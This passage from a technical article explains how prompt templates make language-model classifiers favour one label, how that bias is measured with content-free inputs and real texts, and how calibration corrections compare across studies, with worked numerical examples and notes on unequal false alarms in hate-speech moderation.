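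The effect on each group depends on what share of its posts fall in that range. If 5% of group A's harmless posts and 20% of group B's fall in it, the template's bias wrongly flags four times as large a share of group B's harmless posts. If the shares are equal, the bias adds the same amount to both groups' error rates.

Harmless posts by some groups probably score closer to the cut-off. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which classifiers often mistook African American English or reclaimed slurs for hate speech. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that argued against hate, and content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate expressed without obvious terms, especially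 against LGBTQIA+ people.

A high rate of false alarms for one group does not show whether the group's name or the way its members write causes them. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), Google's Perspective tool flagged 595 texts about gay people, 508 of which were harmless. One harmless text said that gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay. The word "gay" may have triggered the tool, but the texts about other groups did not use the same sentences with only the group's name changed.

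Wang and Song (2026) controlled for this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They tested four current language models on 421 sentences, each written in identical form about seven groups. With the wording held the same, most differences in false alarms disappeared. The earlier differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the full test set contains only for some groups. For these models, unequal false alarms therefore came mainly from what the texts contained. In that situation, a neutral lean to "hate" would add to the inequality.

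Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. A constant bias toward one answer cannot explain this difference, because only the group changed. In their written reasons, the models often described an attack on women as personal dislike, but the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group.

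A bias toward the label "hate" could reduce this second inequality by catching some attacks on women that fall just below the cut-off, but it would also wrongly flag more people who use reclaimed slurs. Prompts can produce such shifts. In *SubData* (2024), three models detected more hate speech when prompted with a left-leaning persona than with a right-leaning one. For Mistral, the odds of detection were 1.36 times as high, a shift of about 0.31 in log-odds. *SubData* describes the effect as a general tightening of thresholds rather than protection for particular groups.

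## Measuring template bias with content-free inputs

Measuring template bias requires access to the model's label probabilities, the template, its label words and a few content-free inputs, but no labelled examples. The model runs once for each input.

### The procedure

1. Fix the template and the label words exactly as the classifier will use them, including spaces and capital letters.
2. Put a content-free string in the slot and read the next-token probability of each label word.
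3. Rescale these probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat with other content-free strings and average the results.
5. Report how far the average is from an equal split and, for two labels, the log-odds.

Liu and Wang used three strings: "N/A", the empty string and "[MASK]", which marks a blank for models such as BERT. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* adds a single space and the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum", and averages over all five to reduce variance.

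For the template "Review: [text] Sentiment:", the results might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Text in the slot | Positive | Negative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.44 |
| Mask placeholder | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Empty string | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.99 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

The last log-odds figure is calculated from the averaged probabilities as log(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20. Averaging the three log-odds gives 2.21, so the choice of method makes little difference when the strings give such similar probabilities.

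The usual distance from an equal split is the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, the calculation that Fei and colleagues used to compare two kinds of random words:

½ × (|0.90 − 0.50| + |0.10 − 0.50|) = 0.40

This distance is the probability that would have to move from Positive to Negative to make the two equal. The distance between any two sets of probabilities ranges from 0 to 1, but the distance from an equal split can be at most 0.50 for two labels and 0.75 for four. A distance of 0.40 is therefore large for two labels and less extreme for four.

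The distance doesn't show which label the template favors, which is one reason to report the log-odds as well. Log-odds also let us compare the template with a real input. The cinema review's log-odds of 1.39 are 0.81 below the template's 2.20, so by this measure the review reduced the odds of Positive by a factor of 2.25.

Rescaling the label probabilities (step 3) before averaging them (step 4) gives each content-free input equal weight. Suppose "N/A" gives Positive 0.46 and Negative 0.04, while the empty string gives them only 0.0088 and 0.0012 because the model expects other words there. Rescaled to sum to 1 for each input, the Positive probabilities are 0.92 and 0.88, which average 0.90. Averaging the raw probabilities first and then rescaling gives 0.919, because "N/A" then counts for about fifty times as much as the empty string.

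### Details that change the result

Removing the space after "Answer:" in an earlier version of Guo and Yuan's template reversed the measured bias and changed the tokens at the label position. Many English tokens include the space before the word, so they fit poorly after a template that already ends in a space.

A label word may have two versions as a token, one with a leading space and one without. Bhatt and Ivanova add the probabilities of both, so "Yes" counts in either form. Measuring only one could miss most of a label's probability.

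Reading only the first token of a longer label is risky here too. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out that "Ab", which can be the first token of "Abbreviation", could also be the start of "Ability" or "About". The content-free measurement has to use the same scoring rule that the classifier uses for real inputs.

Token probabilities are becoming harder to obtain from closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that earlier flagships return them cleanly but newer ones increasingly restrict them, and that methods that depend on them cannot be used with the newest release in several families. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests repeated sampling as a fallback, in which the user runs the same content-free prompt many times and counts how often each label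 appears.

Counting sampled labels is slower and less precise. If the true label probability is 0.90, a sample of 100 labels will usually give an estimate between 0.84 and 0.96, or log-odds between 1.66 and 3.18. Collecting 100 labels may also take several hundred answers, because the model sometimes writes something other than a label.

The sampling temperature also affects the measured probabilities, because it divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so a true probability of 0.90 would appear as 0.75. Bhatt and Ivanova mention sampling at a high temperature as an option for closed models but warn that it may be less precise. Anyone who does this needs to multiply the measured log-odds by the temperature to recover the original value.

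### Which strings to use

Zhao and colleagues compared nine choices of content-free input for classifying news articles as World, Sports, Business or Technology. They used GPT-3 with no demonstrations in the prompt. For each choice, they measured the probability the model gave each label, divided the label's probability on real articles by that value, and recorded the accuracy of the corrected labels.

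| Content-free input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (uncorrected) | 48.5% |
| "abc" | 57.3% |
| "the" | 59.0% |
| "the man." | 62.0% |
| Mask placeholder | 63.8% |
| "N/A" | 64.5% |
| Gibberish, first string | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 64.7% |
| Gibberish, second string | 65.5% |
| "N/A", mask placeholder and empty string, averaged | 66.5% |

Every input raised accuracy above the uncorrected result, so each captured some of the bias. The size of the gain depended on the input. It was 8.8 percentage points for "abc" and 17.0 for the better gibberish string. Differences of about one point, such as that between "N/A" and the empty string, are probably too small to guide a choice.

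Ordinary words did worse than placeholders and gibberish here, perhaps because they carry some evidence about the topic. ABC is a television network, for example, and a model could associate it with business or world news. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their results on film reviews fit it only partly. With one demonstration in the film review prompts, "the" was again poor at 69.1%, but "the man." was the best string at 79.4%. "abc" also beat "N/A" by 77.5% to 74.2%, so a string that works well for one task may be mediocre for another.

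This is a reason to average several strings. The 66.5% for the three-string average slightly overstates how well it works, because Zhao and colleagues chose this combination for its performance on the same news data. The film reviews are a fairer test, and there the combination reached 79.0%, compared with 72.9% to 74.5% for its three strings separately.

The comparison is also limited because it used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and Zhao and colleagues do not state which size they tested. The uncorrected accuracy of 48.5% matches neither of the sizes in their main results, which scored 44.7% and 43.9% on the same task. Accuracy is also only an indirect test of a bias measurement, because two strings could give different label probabilities and still lead to the same number of correct answers, especially if most articles are far from the boundary between two labels.

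### From an empty input to real inputs

Nothing so far explains why "N/A" or an empty slot should reveal the bias on real texts, which is what users care about. Liusie and colleagues connect the two with a derivation that starts from the average preference across real inputs and reaches the empty input through four approximations.

They give each class k a weight, α_k, which multiplies the probability of its label word, w_k. For an input x, the corrected probability of the class is

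α_k P(w_k | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the weighted probabilities of all the label words. The aim is to find weights that make the average of this fraction over real inputs equal to P(y_k), the true share of inputs that belong to the class. If half of all reviews are favourable, for instance, the average corrected probability of Positive should be 0.50.

No one can average over every possible review, so the average is estimated from a finite set of texts. The estimate improves as the set grows, provided the texts resemble those the classifier will receive.

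**A ratio of averages replaces an average of ratios.** The fraction has a different denominator for each input, which makes its average hard to work with. Liusie and colleagues average the top and the bottom separately, the first-order step of a Taylor series:

average of [α_k P(w_k | x) / Z(x)] ≈ α_k P(w_k) / Z

Here P(w_k) is the label word's average next-token probability over real inputs, and Z is the average of Z(x). The two sides are equal if the label words have the same total weighted probability on every input, but they can differ a lot if that total varies. For example, with two reviews and all weights equal to one, Positive and Negative might have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.06 on the first review and 0.01 and 0.04 on the second. The label probabilities of Positive are then 0.80 and 0.20, which average to 0.50, so there is no lean. The ratio of averages is 0.125 / 0.175, or 0.71,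 because the label words have six times as much total probability on the first review as on the second.

**All classes are equally common.** Setting the right-hand side equal to the true share and solving for the weight gives

α_k = Z × P(y_k) / P(w_k)

Z is the same for every class, so it does not affect which class is predicted. If the classes are equally common, P(y_k) is also the same for every class, and the weight is proportional to 1 / P(w_k). For a site where 80% of reviews are favourable, assuming equally common classes would mean treating part of a correct preference for Positive as bias.

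**The empty input stands in for real inputs.** P(w_k) still requires a collection of real texts. Liusie and colleagues replace it with the probability of the label word when the slot is empty:

α_k ≈ 1 / P(w_k | empty input)

If an empty slot makes Positive nine times as probable as Negative, Negative gets nine times the weight.

The first three steps have mathematical support under conditions that a user can state and sometimes check, but the fourth does not. Liusie and colleagues took the idea for the fourth step from Zhao and colleagues' content-free inputs, and experiments are needed to determine whether it works.

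One experiment compared three sets of label weights using FlanT5 large, an instruction-trained model, on Amazon reviews. It kept the same template and varied the label words. The first set of weights came from the empty input, the second equalised the average label probabilities over real reviews, and the third gave the highest accuracy on labelled reviews. The second set had a clear linear relationship with the third. The weights from the empty input also correlated well with the third set, but less directly.

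Both methods assume that the classes are equally common, but only the weights from the empty input also rely on the second and fourth approximations, which probably cause the extra scatter. The plot doesn't show how much each of these two contributes. It supports using an empty input to roughly estimate the bias on real reviews, at least for this model and kind of task, although content-free strings can also fail badly.

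### Measures on real inputs

Bias measurements from content-free inputs can be checked against real texts, and this check is essential after a correction. Dividing by the probabilities measured on "N/A" makes the corrected result on "N/A" exactly 0.50, regardless of how the correction affects predictions on actual reviews. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) raise this objection to an earlier measure by Fei and colleagues, who used the same artificial inputs for both the measure and their correction. Reif and Schwartz propose two measures that use ordinary labelled texts instead.

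The first, BiasScore, applies the total variation distance to average label probabilities. The averaging has two stages. For each true class, take the texts that belong to it and average the probability the model gives to each label. Then average these results over the classes, so that every class counts equally. With p(y) as the final average for label y and K as the number of labels,

BiasScore = ½ × Σ |p(y) − 1/K|

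The first stage keeps an uneven sample from being mistaken for a biased model. Suppose the sample has 24 favourable reviews and 8 unfavourable ones, and the model gives Positive 0.80 on each favourable review and 0.20 on each unfavourable one. The average for Positive over all 32 reviews is 0.65, which would look like a bias of 0.15. Averaging within each true class first, then across the two classes, gives (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50 and a BiasScore of zero.

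Reif and Schwartz computed BiasScore from 32 examples per task, which they kept separate from the rest of the test data. This requires little data, but with fourteen classes it leaves about two examples per class, so a single unusual text can change a class average substantially. If the sample had no examples of a rare class, they left that class out.

BiasScore also measures more than template bias. Real texts contain words from their domain, and those words can themselves push a model toward a label. For example, GPT-J leans toward "hate" on words from Twitter posts, which could raise BiasScore for a template that looks balanced with "N/A" in its slot. A large gap between BiasScore and the "N/A" measurement is a reason to suspect domain-label bias.

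Bhatt and Ivanova apply the same distance to the labels the model chooses instead of its probabilities. They compare how often the model chooses each answer with how often that answer is correct. If half the correct answers are Yes and the model chooses Yes 70% of the time, the distance is 0.20. This measure doesn't reflect how narrowly the model prefers the answer it chooses, while BiasScore is calculated without regard to which answer that is.

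Reif and Schwartz's second measure, the relative standard deviation of class accuracies (RSD), looks at who gets the errors. It starts with the accuracy on each true class, acc_c, and the overall accuracy, acc:

RSD = √[ (1/K) × Σ (acc_c − acc)² ] / acc

The numerator of the RSD resembles the measure that Zheng and colleagues used for option letters. Because the RSD divides by overall accuracy, the same gap between classes gives a higher value when the model is less accurate. With two equally common classes, accuracies of 90% and 70% give an RSD of 0.125, while 30% and 10% give 0.50.

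An RSD of zero means the model is equally accurate on every class. A high value may reflect label bias, but it may also arise because one class is harder. For example, unfavourable reviews may contain more sarcasm, and a model with no bias toward either label could misclassify them more often.

### Average probabilities of 55% and 45%

Reif and Schwartz recommend reporting both of their measures, because each can miss a bias that the other detects. They give the case of a model whose average probabilities are 55% and 45% but which always prefers the same label. Four reviews are enough to show how this happens:

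| True class | Probability of Positive | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.58 | Positive |
| Positive | 0.57 | Positive |
| Negative | 0.53 | Positive |
| Negative | 0.52 | Positive |

The average probability of Positive is 0.55, and it is the same when averaged by true class. But the probability is above the 0.50 cut-off for all four reviews, so the model labels them all Positive, including the two that are unfavourable. Only the two favourable reviews are classified correctly.

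| Measure | Value for the four reviews | Highest possible value with two equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| BiasScore | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distance between chosen and true label shares | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RSD | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bias is small, about 0.20 in log-odds, but the evidence in these reviews shifts the log-odds even less. The favourable reviews still have higher probabilities than the unfavourable ones, so a cut-off of 0.55 would label all four correctly.

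Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 50%, the same as for a model that guesses at random. Guo and Yuan warn about this in balanced two-label tests and look at the log-odds for each input instead. Across 1,502 combinations of model, label words and prompt, most of them with demonstrations, they checked how well log-odds above 3 or below −3 predicted lopsided written answers, meaning that one label made up at least 80% or at most 20% of them. Of the cases this rule flagged, 92.5% were lopsided. It missed 15.3% of the lopsided cases, so smaller log-odds do not guarantee balanced answers.

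BiasScore can also be above zero when RSD is zero. Suppose a model gives Positive 0.99 on every favourable review and 0.41 on every unfavourable one. All its labels are correct, so RSD is zero and the chosen labels occur in their true proportions. But the average probability of Positive is 0.70, which gives a BiasScore of 0.20. The unfavourable reviews are only just below the cut-off, so a few kind words about the acting could easily push one above it. Reif and Schwartz call this a hidden bias, which may produce errors on harder inputs.

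Estimating class accuracies takes more labelled data than estimating average probabilities. With 32 reviews split evenly between two classes, one changed prediction moves a class's accuracy by more than six percentage points, even if the probability only went from 0.51 to 0.49. Reif and Schwartz therefore used the 32 examples for BiasScore and calculated RSD on the main test data, which had at least 300 examples for every task.

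## Does a content-free input reveal the true bias?

Running a template on "N/A" always produces a number. That number is the template's bias on real reviews only if three things are true:

1. The string carries no evidence for any label.
2. Without evidence, an unbiased model would give every label the same probability.
3. The lean the model shows on the string is also present, at the same size, in its log-odds for every real input.

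If all three conditions hold, one measurement is enough to correct the bias. A user whose template leans toward Positive by 2.20 can subtract 2.20 from the log-odds for every review, leaving only the evidence from the review itself. Zhao and colleagues compare this to zeroing a weighing scale, which works because the pan is empty, an empty pan should read zero, and the scale is off by the same amount for every load. Each of these conditions can fail for a language model.

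### Evidence in a "content-free" string

"N/A" is ordinary English, and it appears in many places in a model's training text where something was missing. Fei and colleagues tested whether it is neutral by using it to correct GPT-J's label probabilities on three sentiment datasets, with eight demonstrations in each prompt. The correction tilted the average probabilities slightly further toward Positive.

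The correction takes probability away from whichever label the model favours when given "N/A", so a tilt toward Positive after correction suggests that the model treated "N/A" as more negative than a typical review. The tilt grew when Fei and colleagues used a longer run of "N/A"s, but the same number of random English words did not cause it. Replacing "N/A" with even a single random word improved GPT-J's overall results.

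The length of the content-free input also matters. Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest tenth of the texts in 24 datasets and corrected the predictions for each group using random words of various lengths. Long strings worked better for long texts, and short strings for short texts. The bias therefore depends partly on how much text fills the slot, and a bias measured with a three-character input may not apply to a 200-word review. The empty string contains no words that could count as evidence, but its length is the worst match for a real text.

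Tasks that compare two texts raise a different problem. A single "N/A" may mean little, but two identical strings look like a match. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found this problem on QNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question and labels the pair "entailment" if it does. When both the question and the sentence were replaced with "N/A", as is usual, the model leaned toward "entailment". Zhou and colleagues report the same problem with judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether a word has the same meaning in both.

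With one demonstration per class, content-free correction lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, the smallest Google model tested, from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI. Correction using random words from the dataset instead lowered it to 65.6%. On single film reviews, the "N/A" correction raised accuracy from 93.6% to 95.5%.

The cause of the drop on QNLI is unclear. Dividing by probabilities that favour "entailment" should push real pairs away from that label, yet Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected predictions as biased toward it. With the same correction, the larger PaLM 2-L improved on QNLI from 64.7% to 69.7%.

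Empty slots can work for pairs of texts. Liusie and colleagues used them without demonstrations to judge whether two questions were paraphrases, averaging over six templates and 25 pairs of label words. FlanT5 large improved from 65.4% to 77.4%. Llama-2-chat 7B rose only from 51.0% to 51.8%, although the best possible weights, chosen using the correct labels, would have given 66.8%. FlanT5's training had included similar tasks, which may be why empty slots worked better for it.

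### Equal probabilities or true class shares

Even if a string carries no evidence, it is unclear what an unbiased model should answer. If 80% of the reviews on a site are favourable, an unread review has an 80% chance of being favourable, so a model that gave Positive a probability of 0.80 for an empty slot would be making a sound forecast. Zhao and colleagues call an equal split between the labels ideal but offer no argument for it.

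Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what is in dispute:

log-odds after reading = log-odds before reading + evidence in the review

The two sides disagree about the middle term. Under the equal-probability standard it should be zero. Under the class-share standard it should be the log-odds of the true shares, which for this site are log(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39. If the template leans by 2.20, the choice decides how much of that lean counts as bias. It can also decide the label. The cinema review, which had log-odds of 1.39 before any correction, comes out differently:

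| Standard | Fair log-odds for an empty slot | Amount to subtract | Corrected probability of Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
| True class shares | 1.39 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The argument for equal probabilities is that the model has no information about how this site's reviews are divided, and its user often has none either. The corrected log-odds then measure the weight of evidence in the text, and anyone who later learns the class shares can add their log-odds back. Equal probabilities also keep a rare class from starting at a large disadvantage, which matters if missing a phishing message is worse than checking a harmless one.

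This standard needs no data, but it depends on the choice of labels. A task of judging whether one sentence follows from another can use three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) or two (entailment and not entailment). For the same sentences, the fair starting probability of entailment is one third with three labels and one half with two.

If the true class shares are known and the model weighs the evidence properly, no other starting point produces fewer errors on average. Liusie and colleagues also set their weights to match the true shares, and assume equal shares only where no imbalance is expected. But the user needs a labelled sample or a reliable outside estimate of the shares, and the shares must stay stable. On a film review site, for example, the proportion of positive reviews could fall from 80% to 50% after one bad film.

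Neither argument justifies leaving the model's preference uncorrected. A preference for Positive may come from how common the word is rather than from how many reviews are favourable. GPT-3's preference for "book" over "artist" likewise had nothing to do with the mix of articles. A preference that happens to match the true shares under one pair of label words could disappear under another.

Corrections that use real texts can also misestimate the bias. Subtracting the average log-odds over a batch treats the whole average as bias, including any part that comes from uneven classes. For example, an unbiased model might give favourable reviews log-odds of about 2 and unfavourable ones about −2. If 80% of the batch is favourable, the average is about 1.2. Subtracting it moves a lukewarm but favourable review from 1.0 to about −0.2, so the review is wrongly labelled Negative.

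Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this drawback in *AnyJev Technical Report*, which describes a tool that reads decisions from ordinary language models. Their correction averages the label probabilities over earlier inputs, and they state that it lowers accuracy where one class dominates. They remove only three quarters of the measured bias in log-odds, a fraction they chose using labelled data. Bhatt and Ivanova expect average scores to be equal only when the classes in a dataset are equally common, so they use a balanced sample, which also requires labels.

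Experiments have done little to settle the dispute. Bhatt and Ivanova, like Guo and Yuan, used test sets with classes of equal size, where the two standards give the same answer.

### A lean that changes with the inputs

The claim that a model's lean on a content-free input carries over to real inputs has two parts. The first is that the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every real input, and the second is that the lean on the content-free input equals that amount. The first can be true without the second, just as a scale could be off by 200 grams for every load and still read zero when empty.

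Zhao and colleagues found that biases typically shift a model's outputs in a simple way. In one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave so many reviews a high probability of Positive that the 0.50 cut-off produced frequent false positives. A cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. A single cut-off could hardly have worked so well if the bias had varied widely from review to review. But 0.68 is the best cut-off in hindsight, so the result shows that a good cut-off existed for that prompt, not whether it could have been estimated from "N/A".

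The constant can change with the source of the texts. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to decide whether five lines of a computer log showed an anomaly. They used the same instruction for four kinds of logs, and half of the cases in each were anomalous. Without demonstrations, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported an anomaly in 92.0% of cases from a supercomputer and 11.3% of cases from a distributed file system. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 91.3% and 39.3%.

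No single subtraction could correct errors in opposite directions. But these are written answers from one run, and a low rate need not reflect label bias. The file system's logs often spread the evidence over lines that the model did not receive, so it may have answered "normal" because its input showed nothing wrong.

Fei and colleagues' results on Twitter posts are closer to a direct test, because they compared label probabilities. They averaged over three datasets (hate, irony and offensive language) with strong domain-label bias, the pull of a dataset's typical vocabulary. The scores are macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each class and then averages the classes:

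| Model and number of demonstrations | Uncorrected | Corrected with "N/A" | Corrected with random words from the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, eight | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, eight | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

With two equally common classes, a classifier that gives every text the same label scores 33. The zero-shot "N/A" correction therefore left both models close to useless on these tasks, and did far more damage than with eight demonstrations. The random words helped because they brought the posts' vocabulary into the measurement, but they can also bring in the proportions of the classes. Words drawn from a site with mostly favourable reviews will include more praise than complaint, so this correction may remove part of a justified preference for Positive.

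Bhatt and Ivanova's corrections rarely carried over between prompt formats, and they usually failed to carry over between datasets too. When the model, prompt format and type of question stayed the same, only 200 of 912 transfers between datasets succeeded by the same standard. Between models of the same family, 105 of 1,008 transfers succeeded.

*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias also changes when a system picks new demonstrations for each input, and that measuring it again every time takes a lot of computation. A zero-shot template stays fixed, so it avoids this problem.

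### Guo and Yuan's comparison of corrections

Guo and Yuan's experiment, published in October 2026, separates the two parts of the claim. They tested each of the 100 combinations of their five models and 20 pairs of label words on 200 sentences. Each prompt held eight demonstrations, four per label. They had the data to compare corrections for 86 of the combinations.

In 45 of the 86, the model had collapsed, meaning that it preferred the same label for at least 80% of the sentences. In 38 of those, the figure was at least 95%. The corrections all subtract a number from the log-odds and differ only in where that number comes from:

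| Number subtracted | Collapsed cases rebalanced, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Log-odds for the same sentence without demonstrations | 4 |
| Log-odds for "N/A", a mask placeholder and the empty string, from averaged probabilities | 16 |
| Log-odds for random words from the dataset | 16 |
| Average log-odds over the 200 test sentences | 45 |

Random words did no better than the fixed strings here and corrected nearly the same cases, so a better choice of string would apparently not have corrected the other 29.

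The 45 out of 45 is weak evidence for Guo and Yuan's view that one shared offset explains the collapse. Subtracting the average from any set of numbers centres them on zero, and when half the sentences belong to each class, this will usually split the predicted labels fairly evenly, whatever caused the lean. Accuracy is better evidence because it can improve only if the model was still scoring the two classes differently. Centring restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases, and in 25 of these it reached at least 89%. In the other nine cases, the centred log-odds held no information about the sentences, so subtracting a constant could not have helped.

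In most of these cases, then, a single number would have corrected all 200 sentences, and the content-free strings did not supply it. To see how far they fell short, Guo and Yuan calculated what they call the prior share:

prior share = size of the content-free log-odds / size of the average log-odds on real inputs

Suppose real sentences have average log-odds of 6.0 and the content-free strings give 3.0. The prior share is then 3.0/6.0 = 0.50, and subtracting 3.0 leaves an average of 3.0. If the evidence in each sentence moves the log-odds by only about 1, every sentence still gets the same label. If the content-free strings instead give 5.4, the prior share is 0.90 and the remaining lean is 0.6, which is small enough for the evidence to change the label.

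Among the 38 most severe cases, those with a higher prior share recovered more often after content-free correction. None of the 18 with a share below 0.55 recovered, compared with five of the 15 between 0.55 and 0.80 and four of the five at 0.80 or above. The content-free strings favoured the same label as the real sentences in all 38 cases, but the share of the lean they revealed ranged from 6% to 95%.

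Selecting only collapsed cases probably exaggerates the shortfall, because the prompts in those cases have an unusually large bias on real sentences. Content-free correction disrupted only two of the 41 combinations that had not collapsed.

The same label words can have very different prior shares in different models. For "circle" and "square", Guo and Yuan found:

| Model | Prior share | Share of sentences labelled "circle" after correction |
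|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| LLaDA-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| LLaDA-Base | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| iLLaDA | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The 0.55 boundary describes these 38 cases, and Guo and Yuan drew it after seeing the results. It also has limited practical use, because calculating a prior share requires the average log-odds over real inputs, and anyone who has that average could subtract it directly.

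Content-free strings did even worse with four labels. Guo and Yuan extended the test to sorting news articles into four topics, using seven models and twelve sets of label words, some of them unrelated to news. Content-free correction repaired 49 of 894 collapsed cases, while batch centring repaired 824. Bhatt and Ivanova also found that content-free correction did worse with four options than with two, using Llama-3.1-8B and two demonstrations. It raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points on four sets of yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points on four sets of exam questions with options A to D.

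### What eight demonstrations leave open

Guo and Yuan did not test corrections on zero-shot prompts, so the 16 out of 45 is not an estimate of how often content-free correction works on such prompts. Demonstrations add their own biases, and part of the bias that "N/A" did not reveal may come from how a model combines eight examples with a real sentence. The result for one of their models, LLaDA-Base, is consistent with this. With "positive" and "negative" as label words, content-free correction kept the model balanced with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 it again answered "positive" every time.

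Their zero-shot measurements support the same conclusion. Across all the demonstration counts they tried, 45 combinations of model and label pair tended to collapse, and in 33 of these the zero-shot log-odds had already favoured the winning label. Yet subtracting the zero-shot log-odds repaired only four of the cases that collapsed with eight demonstrations. This subtraction also removes any evidence the model had found in the sentence without demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt and the same prompt with demonstrations can lean in the same direction by very different amounts.

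Results from zero-shot prompts are mixed. Liusie and colleagues reported the best results. On Amazon reviews, weights estimated with the input slot left empty raised FlanT5 large's average accuracy from 86.0% to 95.0%. The best possible weights would have given 96.1%.

Patel and colleagues compared content-free correction with batch calibration on their log data, using the label probabilities of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B. Without demonstrations, five of the eight combinations of model and dataset were lopsided, with more than 85% or fewer than 15% of cases labelled anomalous. Content-free correction reduced the number to three. Batch calibration, which rebalanced every case for Guo and Yuan, increased it to six.

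An average can fail in this way when the scores are skewed. If nine cases have log-odds of 1 and the tenth has −9, the average is zero, so centring changes nothing and nine of the ten keep the same label. Patel and colleagues do not say whether their scores were skewed like this. They also give no accuracy figures for the corrected labels, so the count of three could include combinations that became balanced without becoming more accurate.

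## Why a template favours one label

Training adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to whatever token comes next in real text. This doesn't require the model to give two label words equal probability. After "Review: N/A Sentiment:", the model's probabilities reflect what tends to follow such words on web pages and in books, and "Positive" may follow them more often than "Negative".

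Without demonstrations, a model may not continue the template with a label. Guo and Yuan had their five models write an answer after a sentence and the word "Answer:". In 47 of 50 combinations of model and label pair, at least 98% of the answers were neither label word. When LLaDA-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, wrote neither label, it gave answers such as numbers, star ratings and "yes" or "no", which are common after "Answer:" in ordinary text. "Circle" and "square" are both unlikely words at that point, and there is no reason to expect their small probabilities to be equal.

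Some templates imitate ordinary text more closely than others. One of the 15 film-review formats that Zhao and colleagues tried resembles an encyclopedia page, with the heading "Critical reception" and the review presented as a quotation from Roger Ebert. It ends with "the overall critical reception of the film was", which the model completes with "good" or "bad". Another format puts only the word "I" after the review, with "liked" and "hated" as label words. The label favoured by the first format probably depends on how encyclopedias describe films, and the label favoured by the second on how often people write that they liked something rather than hated it.

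### The pull of the word and the pull of the wording

A label word can be likely after a template because it is common everywhere or because it fits that template. A short calculation separates the two. Let P(w) be the probability of word w in text as a whole, and let r(w) be the factor by which the template raises it, so that P(w | template) = P(w) × r(w). Then

log-odds after the template = log [P(Positive) / P(Negative)] + log [r(Positive) / r(Negative)]

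With invented numbers, the lean of 2.20 from the earlier examples could arise like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in text as a whole | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Factor added by the template | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Probability after the template | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 2.20 |

The label word and the template's wording contribute equally here, but they could also work against each other. Suppose Positive starts out three times as likely as Negative. If a template such as "Test result:" raised the probability of Negative by a factor nine times as large as it did for Positive, Negative would become three times as likely as Positive.

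Rewriting the template doesn't change the first row, but it can change the second, which depends on both the word and the template's wording.

### Does the more common word win?

Zhao and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 favours more common label words, using the 14 topics of DBPedia and prompts without demonstrations. They compared how often GPT-3 predicted each label with the label's frequency in Google Ngrams, which counts words in scanned books. The correlation was 0.67, so frequency accounts for about 45% of the variation in how often GPT-3 predicted each label. With only 14 labels, the estimate is rough, and a true correlation anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 would fit the data.

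In the same analysis, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". But the template opens with a sentence that lists all 14 topics, with "Artist" third and "Book" last. A tendency to repeat recent words would also favour "Book", so word frequency may not explain the whole gap.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in factual questions, which have no list of options. GPT-3 often answered with a common name such as "America" when the correct answer was rarer. This is consistent with a bias toward common words, although a common name may also be a sensible guess when the model hasn't learned the fact.

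Guo and Yuan found much less support for word frequency as an explanation. They looked at cases where a model given at least four demonstrations had collapsed onto one label, and one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. The model favoured the more common word in 7 of 14 cases, the rate expected by chance.

Guo and Yuan predicted the favoured label better with a different measurement. They removed both the demonstrations and the sentence, leaving only the answer slot, and read the logits of the two label words there. The word with the higher logit was later the favoured label in 28 of 37 cases, and in 18 of the 21 cases where the logits differed by more than 1. They conclude that the preference is internal to the model, not an effect of word frequency.

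That conclusion goes too far, because the bare slot measures the preference regardless of its cause, and word frequency could be one of the causes. The result of 28 of 37 shows that much of the preference exists before the model receives any demonstrations, but not where it comes from.

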